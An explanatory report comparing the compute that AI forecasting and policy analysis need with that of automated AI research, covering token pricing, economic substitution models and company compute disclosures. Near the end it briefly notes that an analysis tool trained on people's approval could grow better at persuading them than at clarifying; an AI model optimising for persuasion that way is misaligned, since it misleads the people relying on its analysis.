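# How much compute AI forecasting and policy analysis need compared with automated AI research

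## The two kinds of work and what each spends compute on

Analysis work is forecasting, policy analysis and strategic analysis that AI systems do to inform decisions. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems by proposing a change to a model, writing the code for it and testing whether it helps. Both need compute, which means processing power and also the amount of calculation a job takes. Analysis work uses it mainly to run existing models. Automated AI research runs existing models too, but it also has to train new ones to find out which ideas work.

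An AI company has to decide how many chips to use for advice on questions such as whether to release a model, and how many to use for building the next one. It can do both if good analysis takes almost no compute, but it has to choose between them if the analysis takes thousands of AI workers running for weeks.

### Training, inference and the price of a token

During training, a model learns patterns from very large collections of data, and during inference, the trained model is used on new material. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the USCC, a US commission on relations with China, wrote for Congress, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, compares training to producing a film, which is a huge one-time expense, and inference to streaming it, which costs very little per viewing. The comparison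 fits a short chat better than a model that works on one task for hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers now widely use test-time scaling, which means using more inference compute to improve an answer.

Much of this calculation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours.

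Outside customers usually see a different unit. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In the USCC's example, "unbelievable" may split into "un", "believe" and "able".) Customers' software reaches the model through an application programming interface, or API, and the API price is what they pay per token. Input and output usually have separate prices, so the bill for a job is:

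input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The API price includes the developer's margin, so it usually overstates what the same work costs the developer in-house. But it leaves out the opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same compute, which can be well above the list price when chips are short.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or code. Software sends the model the task, and the model writes a request, such as a search query. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes its next request. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. An agent run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish.

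The model rereads the whole text at every step, so the number of tokens it processes grows faster than the text itself. In a hypothetical run of 30 steps, each adding 5,000 tokens, the final text is 150,000 tokens long, but the model processes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or about 2.3 million. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, that costs about $4.65. Providers commonly discount text the model has already processed, so a real bill would probably be lower.

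### A forecast and a research project, step by step

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a tool from FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the tool had assigned parts of the task to three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. Alexander paid $8 in credits, a retail price that is only loosely related to the compute used.

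The basic design for this kind of tool comes from Halawi and colleagues (2024). According to accelxr's *Automated Oracle*, the system breaks the question into narrower searches, ranks the articles it finds and condenses them until the model can read them all at once. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) goes further by letting the model choose its own searches and refine them based on what it finds. The model then weighs the evidence and gives a probability.

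Many systems do this several times and combine the forecasts into one, called an ensemble. Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that an ensemble of several models rivalled human forecasters, but *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out the weakness that they tested only 30 questions. Ten separate runs use ten times as much compute as one, but searching once and having the model read the same results ten times uses much less than ten full runs.

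Apart from the search engine's own computing, all of this compute is inference, and most of it is probably used for reading. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, estimates that more than 80% of forecasting work is research and reasoning about checkable facts in the present.

Suppose an agent sets out to improve how a model learns. It uses tokens to read papers and earlier results, find an idea, and write the code. To test the idea, it also has to train small models with and without the change, and repeat the runs because results vary by chance. If it tries five settings three times each, on eight GPUs for ten hours a run, that takes 1,200 GPU-hours. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a promising result needs a larger test. Two runs on 256 GPUs for 100 hours each add 51,200 GPU-hours.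 At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments cost about $105,000. If the agent spent $100 on tokens for the thinking, coding, and analysis, that would be about a thousandth of the total.

These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the last step. If the agent had stopped after the small runs, the experiments would have cost $2,400 and the tokens would have been about 4% of the total cost. This spending is called experiment compute, meaning computation that tests research ideas, mostly by training or running models at various scales. A developer's research compute is broader and covers experiments, data generation, unreleased models and the final training runs that produce released models. Like analysis, research also uses some inference. Developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code and generate synthetic training data, according to the *International AI Safety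 Report 2026*.

Analysis doesn't use as much compute on experiments because experiments can't settle many of its questions. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates "understanding" (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy) from "building" (coding, AI research, robotics), and argues that building typically has better empirical feedback. An AI researcher can get an answer from a training run, but someone asking whether two governments will sign a treaty by 2030 has to wait. Extra compute for analysis therefore goes mainly to more reading and thinking, and nobody can check straight away whether it helped.

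### One answer, many answers kept current, and the tools

The cost of one answer is the easiest figure to find. Schwarz says in The Transcript Desk's interview that a state-of-the-art forecast costs "about a dollar or two" but can cost a lot more. He sells forecasts, so he has some reason to stress how cheap they are, but Alexander's figure of $8 is in roughly the same range.

The cost of keeping a large body of analysis up to date is roughly the number of questions times the updates per year times the cost per run. At $2 a run, updating forecasts on 10,000 questions costs about $1 million a year if done weekly and $7.3 million if done daily. An operator could spend less by redoing only the forecasts that the day's news affects. The forecasts should also be consistent with one another. Nobody would compare all of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 forecasts, but finding the contradictions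 that matter takes additional compute.

When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, Schwarz used 33 linked forecasts, each of which took little compute, to predict what would happen. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners did, but everyone regained it at the same time. Running each forecast again with the same assumption wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

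Developing the tools adds to the cost, and analysis does need experiments at this stage. FutureSearch tests its forecasters by "past-casting", which means giving a model a snapshot of the internet from some months ago and asking about events that have happened since. If a test set had 500 questions at $2 each, one test would cost $1,000, and testing a hundred versions of the tool would cost $100,000 before it had any outside users. Developers can also adjust the model itself through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts).

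Training the underlying model used more compute than any of these, but counting that compute toward analysis would be misleading. The developer trained the model to sell it for many purposes and would have done so even without any demand for forecasts.

### Two views of how much analysis needs

On one view, the compute needed for analysis is negligible. Human forecasting relies on tournaments and markets largely because people need a reason to take part. AI systems don't, so an organisation can request a forecast whenever it wants one. Ordinary software could forecast in the background how long a project will take or how well a product will sell. It could also store these forecasts, so that answering a similar question later would use compute only for the parts that differ. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which forecasts are as easy to get as search results. Alexander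 writes in Astral Codex Ten that the alternative is to pay a team of human superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) tens of thousands of dollars and wait for weeks.

A rough calculation shows why people find this view persuasive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference on the same model. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes as much compute as using it to process thirty trillion, which is enough for about thirteen million runs like the 30-step example above. This comparison somewhat understates what inference requires, because writing text one token at a time tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. But only an enormous correction would make the compute for a single forecast large relative to training.

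The opposing view is that the questions most worth answering are research projects. Nobody can settle in five minutes whether a safety policy will hold up under competition, or which of several new technologies will arrive first. Such a question breaks into dozens of smaller ones, many of which nobody has researched, and each could occupy an agent for a long time. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* applies this view to macrostrategy, meaning big-picture reasoning about how the arrival of very capable AI could go. The paper calls for a plan to increase the output of such research a hundredfold. It recommends being ready to spend far more than $100 million on inference, and securing commitments now from compute providers and AI companies for future capacity. That figure shows how much spending some serious people think the work could absorb, but it isn't evidence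 that spending that much would produce better research than spending less.

Alexander's article contains a small case that supports them. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement has put its money and effort into getting such a treaty, and he didn't give up on it. He decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at. He may be wrong, and he admits that this looks bad. Still, the forecasts took little compute and didn't persuade him, so they are weak evidence of how much compute a persuasive forecast would need.

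Forethought and Schwarz each hold parts of both views. The *Design sketches* propose a scenario-planning tool that runs hundreds of simulations of a policy and then starts an automated research project on the results. Forethought says in the sketches that language models can run many scenarios "cheaply", and a few pages later that tools of this sort "may require large inference budgets". Schwarz quotes a price of a dollar or two, while his company works on ways to make much larger spending worthwhile. He says his co-founder Lawrence Phillips noticed that, from about January or February 2026, using more tokens on a broad research task began to produce better answers. Before that, the extra work tended to turn into nonsense. Schwarz calls FutureSearch's own results on linked forecasts preliminary.

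These beliefs are compatible if we distinguish the price of analysis from the quantity worth buying. If a question matters enough, a funder should keep buying analysis as long as the next dollar spent brings more than a dollar of benefit. When labour is abundant and cheap, that may mean buying a lot of it. The organisation of the work then matters a great deal, because forecasters who each tackle the whole question will read the same articles. A coordinated group of agents can split the question up, put most of the effort where it looks promising and save what they find for the next question. This makes each unit of compute more valuable, but it needn't reduce total spending, because a better return is a reason to buy more while plenty of useful questions are still open.

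### When competition for compute binds

Competition for compute is binding when an organisation skips analysis worth doing because it uses the compute for something else. Analysis is worth doing if its benefit exceeds the direct cost of running it. Suppose a piece of analysis costs $2 in chip time and brings $5 of benefit, while the same chip time would bring $8 if spent on AI research. The organisation sensibly picks the research, but competition is still binding because the analysis was worth doing.

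Analysis may be competing with research for compute even if its share is tiny. Suppose two companies each have 100 units of compute and give one to analysis. At the first, the analysts wanted only one unit. At the second, they had worthwhile uses for ten, but the other nine went to research. Analysis gets 1% at both companies, but competition limits it only at the second. The companies differ in how much analysis would have been worth doing, which records of compute use don't show.

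When analysis goes undone, the reason may also be something other than a lack of compute. Schwarz told The Transcript Desk that he showed an early forecaster to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers, and was shocked that they struggled to think of anything to ask it, even though they spent their days making decisions that rested on implicit forecasts. More chips would not have helped them think of questions, though the forecaster dated from late 2023 and wasn't very accurate, which probably made it harder for them to see a use for it.

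A company might have spare compute for most of the year but run short during the one week in which it must decide how to respond to a dangerous new capability, when its researchers want the same chips. The yearly average would not show this shortage. This is one reason to take seriously Forethought's advice to arrange priority access in advance, even if one thinks analysis usually needs little compute.

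## What economic models say about the division of compute

How much compute an AI company will spare for analysis depends on how useful the same chips would be for AI research. Economists who model AI research treat it as production from two inputs, experiments and cognitive labour. Cognitive labour covers thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Once AI systems do the research, a company gets this labour by running models, so the labour input becomes inference compute. The division of compute then depends on how well inference and experiments can replace each other.

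### A formula for research output

Let L be the amount of cognitive labour and E the amount of experiments. A common formula for research output R is

R = (g × L^ρ + (1 − g) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1)/s

The weight g, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters, and s is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about s% more labour per experiment. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because s stays the same whatever the amounts of labour and experiments.

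When s is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon have little to do without extra experiments. At s = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. At s = 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use R = L^g × E^(1 − g) instead.

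To divide its budget well, the company compares what one more dollar adds in each use. One more unit of labour adds output in proportion to g × L^(ρ − 1), and one more unit of experiments in proportion to (1 − g) × E^(ρ − 1). Dividing each by its price, p_L or p_E, gives output per dollar. If one figure is higher, the company can gain by moving money there, so at the best division they are equal:

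g × L^(ρ − 1) / p_L = (1 − g) × E^(ρ − 1) / p_E

Solving for L/E and multiplying by p_L/p_E gives the ratio of spending on inference to spending on experiments:

(p_L × L) / (p_E × E) = (g / (1 − g))^s × (p_L / p_E)^(1 − s)

Suppose labour becomes ten times cheaper while the price of experiments stays the same. The ratio of labour spending to experiment spending is then multiplied by about 0.32 if s = 0.5, and by 10 if s = 2. A company that spent $10 million of its $100 million research budget on inference would cut that to about $3.4 million in the first case and raise it to about $53 million in the second. In both cases it would get more labour than before, because each dollar would buy ten times as much.

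Price changes affect the ratio of spending on thinking to spending on experiments only if they change the relative price of the two. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of both training and running AI models about every six months. If both improve at the same pace, a dollar buys twice as much thinking and twice as many experiments of a given size, and the spending ratio stays the same at any value of s. The ratio does change if, for example, experiments have to grow to stay informative.

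In principle, an outsider could use a company's accounts to estimate how much more research it would get from more of each input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when a company divides its budget in the cheapest way, using 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. If inference takes 10% of the budget, 1% more inference yields about 0.1% more research. But they found almost no data on inference's share of spending.

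### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

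Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu therefore regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of wages divided by the price of compute. The slope, their estimate of s, was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

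In a second version, they replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, because much smaller experiments may reveal little about those models. Compute had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour and large experiments work only in fixed proportions.

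The two estimates imply opposite shifts in spending. If labour becomes ten times cheaper, the ratio of spending on inference to spending on experiments rises about 38-fold at s = 2.58 and falls to a tenth of its original value at s = 0.

The data aren't good enough to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, constant for the whole decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

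The first estimate is also fragile. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies that the inputs are complements, in which case cheaper labour would slightly lower inference's share of spending. With a standard error of about 0.1, the 0.89 estimate is also compatible with s = 1.

Both estimates describe human staff, since Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. Applying them to inference requires assuming that AI labour can fully replace human labour. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. A simpler option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers,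 twice as much compute, or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomised compute budgets.

Newer theory still doesn't cover how compute is divided among all its uses in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI labour can take over from human labour, but leaves that division to later work.

### Davidson's doubts about a compute bottleneck

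Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks a shortage of experiments will hold research back less than standard economic estimates suggest. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he asks whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If s is below 1, the CES formula caps the speed of research, however many AI researchers a company adds. Davidson starts from equal amounts of labour and compute and weights them equally, which puts the cap at 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting speed. The table gives this cap for several values of s, next to the change in the spending ratio when labour becomes ten times cheaper.

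| s | ρ | Highest speed with unlimited labour | New spending ratio, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 0.32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times | 0.52 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 0.68 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000 times | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | no ceiling | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | no ceiling | 10 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing. That would cap AI research at about six times its present speed, which Davidson finds implausibly low. Studies of other industries typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. And they mostly cover short periods, before firms have reorganised around the newly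 abundant input. Reorganising may take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems might do it in days or weeks.

He also argues that the number of experiments is what matters, and that this number can grow on the same chips as software becomes more efficient. Researchers with plenty of labour could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the failures early. Or they could improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as writing better software around an existing model, and one such way would be enough.

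A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress didn't slow down. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. If so, part of the progress that Davidson credits to research may have come from growth in the models themselves, and a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on that part continuing.

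A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the formula itself, because its predictions depend on the starting point and it treats compute and labour alike. If today's researchers had only an abacus, the formula would imply that no amount of computing power could make them more than about four times faster. The commenter wrote that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour has grown by perhaps three or four. A formula that fits small changes around today's mix of inputs may be useless for changes that large.

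Davidson's best guess puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, so s lies between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, and he says that he wrote the post quickly and could easily change his mind. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the authors of Cunningham and colleagues' paper reach a similarly open verdict. They consider bottlenecks in data, training, inference and experiments, and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. (METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.)

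Even if Davidson's range for s is right, this model implies that a company spending 10% of its research budget on inference would still spend only 7% to 10% after labour became ten times cheaper. Most of the compute would move to inference only if s were well above 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate.

### What one more AI researcher costs

A rough calculation suggests that an AI researcher's experiments could cost far more than running the AI itself. If a company gives each AI researcher 2,000 GPUs for experiments, at $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments cost 2,000 × $2 × 8,760, or about $35 million a year. If the AI researcher writes 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and waits for results for the rest, at $15 per million tokens, its output costs about $8,300 a year. This leaves out the tokens it reads, but even an inference bill a hundred times higher would be only a little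 over 2% of the total.

The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 2,000 GPUs. If each researcher had one GPU, the experiments would cost $17,500 a year, and the $8,300 of writing would be about a third of the total. But a researcher with one GPU can test only small ideas, so the realistic number again depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that compute for experiments is so scarce that an AI company may not want AI researchers at all. Its "extremely rough" guess is that about 60% of an AI company's compute serves customers, 20% goes to the largest training run, 10% to experiments and 10% to everything else. Any compute for AI researchers would have to come out of the experiments' share. On this argument, if the AI researchers' ideas are no better than those of the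 best human researchers, the company should run zero copies, because the humans already have more good ideas than the company has the compute to test, and it would never use ideas that are only 90% as good.

The magazine quotes Sholto Douglas, then a Google DeepMind researcher, who guessed that the Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. If that relationship held for small changes, losing 1% of the compute would slow progress by about 0.7%. Moving 1% of a company's experiment compute to AI researchers would therefore be worthwhile only if they sped up the research by more than about 0.7%.

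That bar is low if thinking takes as little compute as in the calculation above. A year of the AI researcher's writing uses as much compute as the 2,000 GPUs provide in two hours. If it spots one faulty experiment and saves three hours on those GPUs, it has saved more compute than its writing used, even if its own ideas are mediocre. The magazine's argument is more convincing against letting AI researchers run their own experiments, because those would displace experiments by people with better judgement.

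It also underrates the value of having many ideas. A source whose ideas are worse on average may still produce the best one, but the company has to recognise it, which the Inference Magazine article predicts will be hard. The article dates from early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that by July 2026 OpenAI was reporting a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, so at least one company has found it worthwhile to spend more on inference.

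### How research can crowd out cheap analysis

Forecasting and policy analysis need few experiments once the tools exist, so a simpler model with inference as the only input suits them better. Let A be a company's yearly spending on inference for analysis, at list prices, and let the value of the analysis be

w × ln(1 + A/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The amount w sets how valuable analysis is overall, and a sets how quickly the returns diminish. An extra dollar adds w/(a + A), so when A equals a, it adds half as much as the first dollar did.

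Now let k be the opportunity cost per dollar of compute. The company should buy analysis until the last dollar brings exactly k. Setting w/(a + A) equal to k gives

A = w/k − a

or nothing, if that is negative. As an illustration with invented numbers, take w = $50 million and a = $1 million. If compute is worth only its price elsewhere, k is 1 and the company spends $49 million on analysis. If a dollar of compute brings $10 in AI research, spending falls to $4 million. At k = 50 it falls to nothing.

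In all three cases, the analysis takes the same compute per question, and the first dollar spent on it would bring $50 of benefit. At k = 10, the company drops $45 million of analysis that would have brought about $115 million, because the same compute brings it $450 million in research. Competition for compute therefore limits how much analysis the company does. The public might still prefer the analysis if much of its benefit, such as a warning about a dangerous model, would have gone to people outside the company.

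k could plausibly rise a lot. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines compute costing 15 times today's spot price once AI can do more of the work that top people do. Low-value uses such as AI-generated short videos would then be "priced out". If k were 15 in the illustration, the company would buy about $2.3 million of analysis at today's prices. The value of research compute could also rise if AI systems become better at improving their successors. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has recently raised research productivity by around 9%. If that figure reached 15%, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, and they think the figure has been rising.

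Making analysis cheaper only partly protects spending on it. If better tools cut the compute needed for every piece of analysis a hundredfold, a falls to $10,000. The company now buys some analysis even at k = 50, but it spends about $1 million, 98% less than the $50 million it would spend at k = 1.

This happens because a logarithm never levels off, so more analysis is always worth buying at a low enough price. If the value instead leveled off at $50 million, following the formula w × (1 − e^(−A/a)) with the original w and a, the first dollar would still bring $50. But the company would want only $3.9 million of analysis at k = 1 and $1.6 million at k = 10, and the smaller amount would provide more than 80% of the value of the larger one. Competition for compute therefore does much less damage if a modest amount of analysis provides most of what decision-makers need to know.

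### When the tools need research of their own

Analysis can be done without experiments, but improving its tools requires them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that building better tools for finding out what is true, including AI forecasters, might take a lot of compute. The main limits on these tools are now the quality of the underlying models and the effort developers put in. As AI takes over more of the development work, an organisation with a large compute budget could make rapid progress by using that compute to run AI researchers and experiments, and perhaps to train specialised models. The best tools may therefore come from the organisations with the most money.

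This kind of tool-building belongs with AI research in the CES formula, because it needs both labour and experiments. But its experiments can use much less compute, because past-casting a new version of a forecaster takes only inference.

The $1,000 test on 500 questions could still miss small improvements. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting an improvement a quarter as large takes 16 times as many, or 8,000 questions at a cost of $16,000. An automated programme that tested 1,000 versions this carefully would spend $16 million. That is far more than most users of forecasts would pay, but less than half the cost of the compute that one AI researcher with 2,000 GPUs uses in a year. If the finished tool made ten million forecasts, development would add $1.60 to the cost of each. Training a specialised model would cost extra, depending on the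 model's size and how long it was trained.

More compute helps improve a tool only if developers can tell which version is better. Forethought expects automated research to work fairly well for forecasting, because developers can eventually check forecasts against events, although for the distant future this takes too long to be useful. Philosophical and other conceptual work is harder because people are poor judges of whether an argument has clarified something or only feels satisfying. A tool trained on people's approval could become better at persuading them, and more compute would make that worse. Forethought also expects low adoption and lack of trust to limit some tools, and more compute can't directly fix either problem.

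The argument shows that these tools can need a substantial budget of their own, most clearly in forecasting, but not that the budget must approach that of AI research. Forethought favors spending early because AI progress may be too fast for society to wait until the tools are trivially cheap. If fast progress also makes research compute more valuable, developers would want chips for the tools just when k is high. A funder who wants the tools by then would do better to build them before k rises.

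## What company records show about AI research

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, stock-market filings and a few company posts. These sources give a fair idea of how much compute goes to research and how much to serving customers. They show much less about how research compute is split between running experiments and running the agents that write code and interpret results, although the economic models depend on that split.

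### How much of research goes to final training runs

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. In documents that journalists later saw, OpenAI told investors that it would spend $3 billion that year on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising means spreading a cost over several years' accounts, so $1 billion in one year's accounts can stand for a larger bill. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion, which brings OpenAI's total research compute to $5 billion. (Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research takes a third as much as training matches the figures before this adjustment. After it, the fraction is two thirds.)

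Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated how many calculations the training took and what it would cost to rent the chips to do them. The estimates for all the final runs total a little under $500 million, or 9.6% of research compute. The share would be about 12% without the adjustment for amortisation and 7% if OpenAI spreads the cost over four years, so the result doesn't depend much on the amortisation assumption. A bigger weakness is that the investor documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter.

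In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated this analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

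MiniMax's higher share depends on the final run for its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works. That would raise the share of final runs, which fits MiniMax's figures but not Z.ai's.

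These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments make up a smaller share of the calculations, because chips often sit idle between experiments or after a failed job, while engineers keep them busy during a final run. Spending is the better measure of competition for chips, because nobody else can use a chip that a research team has reserved, even if it is idle.

The compute a company uses for final training runs can also fall while its research compute rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, in a year when OpenAI expected its research compute to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. More recent runs are larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the run for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000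 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If that run took 100 days at $4 per GPU-hour, both guesses, it cost about $1 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, even a run of this size would be only about 4% of OpenAI's research compute.

Some of the remaining research compute is inference. Companies run models to generate synthetic training data and, in reinforcement learning, to attempt tasks that software then scores. Neither use substitutes for researchers' thinking, so counting all of a research department's inference would overstate the labour input in the economic models.

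### The split between research and customers

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | about $7 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | at least 66% |
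| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2025 figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which took the two Chinese companies' spending from their listing documents but had only press reports for Anthropic. It inferred the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming the other 60% paid for inference. The two Anthropic figures add up to $6.8 billion, which is fairly close to the $7.3 billion total that the Wall Street Journal later took from Anthropic's draft prospectus, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

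Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split between research and serving customers for OpenAI in 2025. The $7 billion in the table is a reported $16 billion cloud bill minus the projected $9 billion for research. OpenAI's inference figures probably leave out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which would make the true customer share higher.

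The newest figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. These uses grew from about half of compute spending to two thirds in a year, while revenue grew 14-fold. OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, so the share can rise or fall as a company succeeds commercially.

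If Anthropic staff use Claude to forecast a competitor's next release or analyse a proposed law, the cost of that compute is probably included in the $5.93 billion, along with the cost of training runs. Outsiders can't separate the two. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it allocates it.

The prospectus does help estimate the opportunity cost of compute. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the half-year and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so work that would cost a customer $1,000 costs Anthropic about $150 to run, on average. But Anthropic also wrote that its customers consistently want more compute than it can supply. If a policy team inside the company uses that $150 of compute, Anthropic may lose a $1,000 sale. The API price is therefore much higher than the direct cost, but it may be about right as an estimate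 of the opportunity cost.

This figure is an average over subscriptions and API sales, and the customers still waiting may be worth less than current ones. Partner fees and marketing also take about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. Still, Anthropic gives research about twice as much compute as it gives customers, even though it is turning customers away. If its managers divide the compute sensibly, they must expect the last dollar of research compute to be worth about as much as the sales it displaces.

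### The inference that research staff use

OpenAI has published the most about what its researchers spend on AI agents. According to its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices by mid-August, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agents running) for every human workday.

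In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the recent doubling time of this spending at roughly one month. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, gives October figures of $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. The September figures were $1,500 and $11,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In one month, the median rose by about 60% and the 90th percentile more than doubled.

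These figures leave out the cost of the experiments that the agents start. They cover most but not all use of coding agents, and "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Agent-workdays measure time, not achievement. An agent may finish a task that would take a person eight hours in one hour, or spend eight hours on something it gets wrong. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

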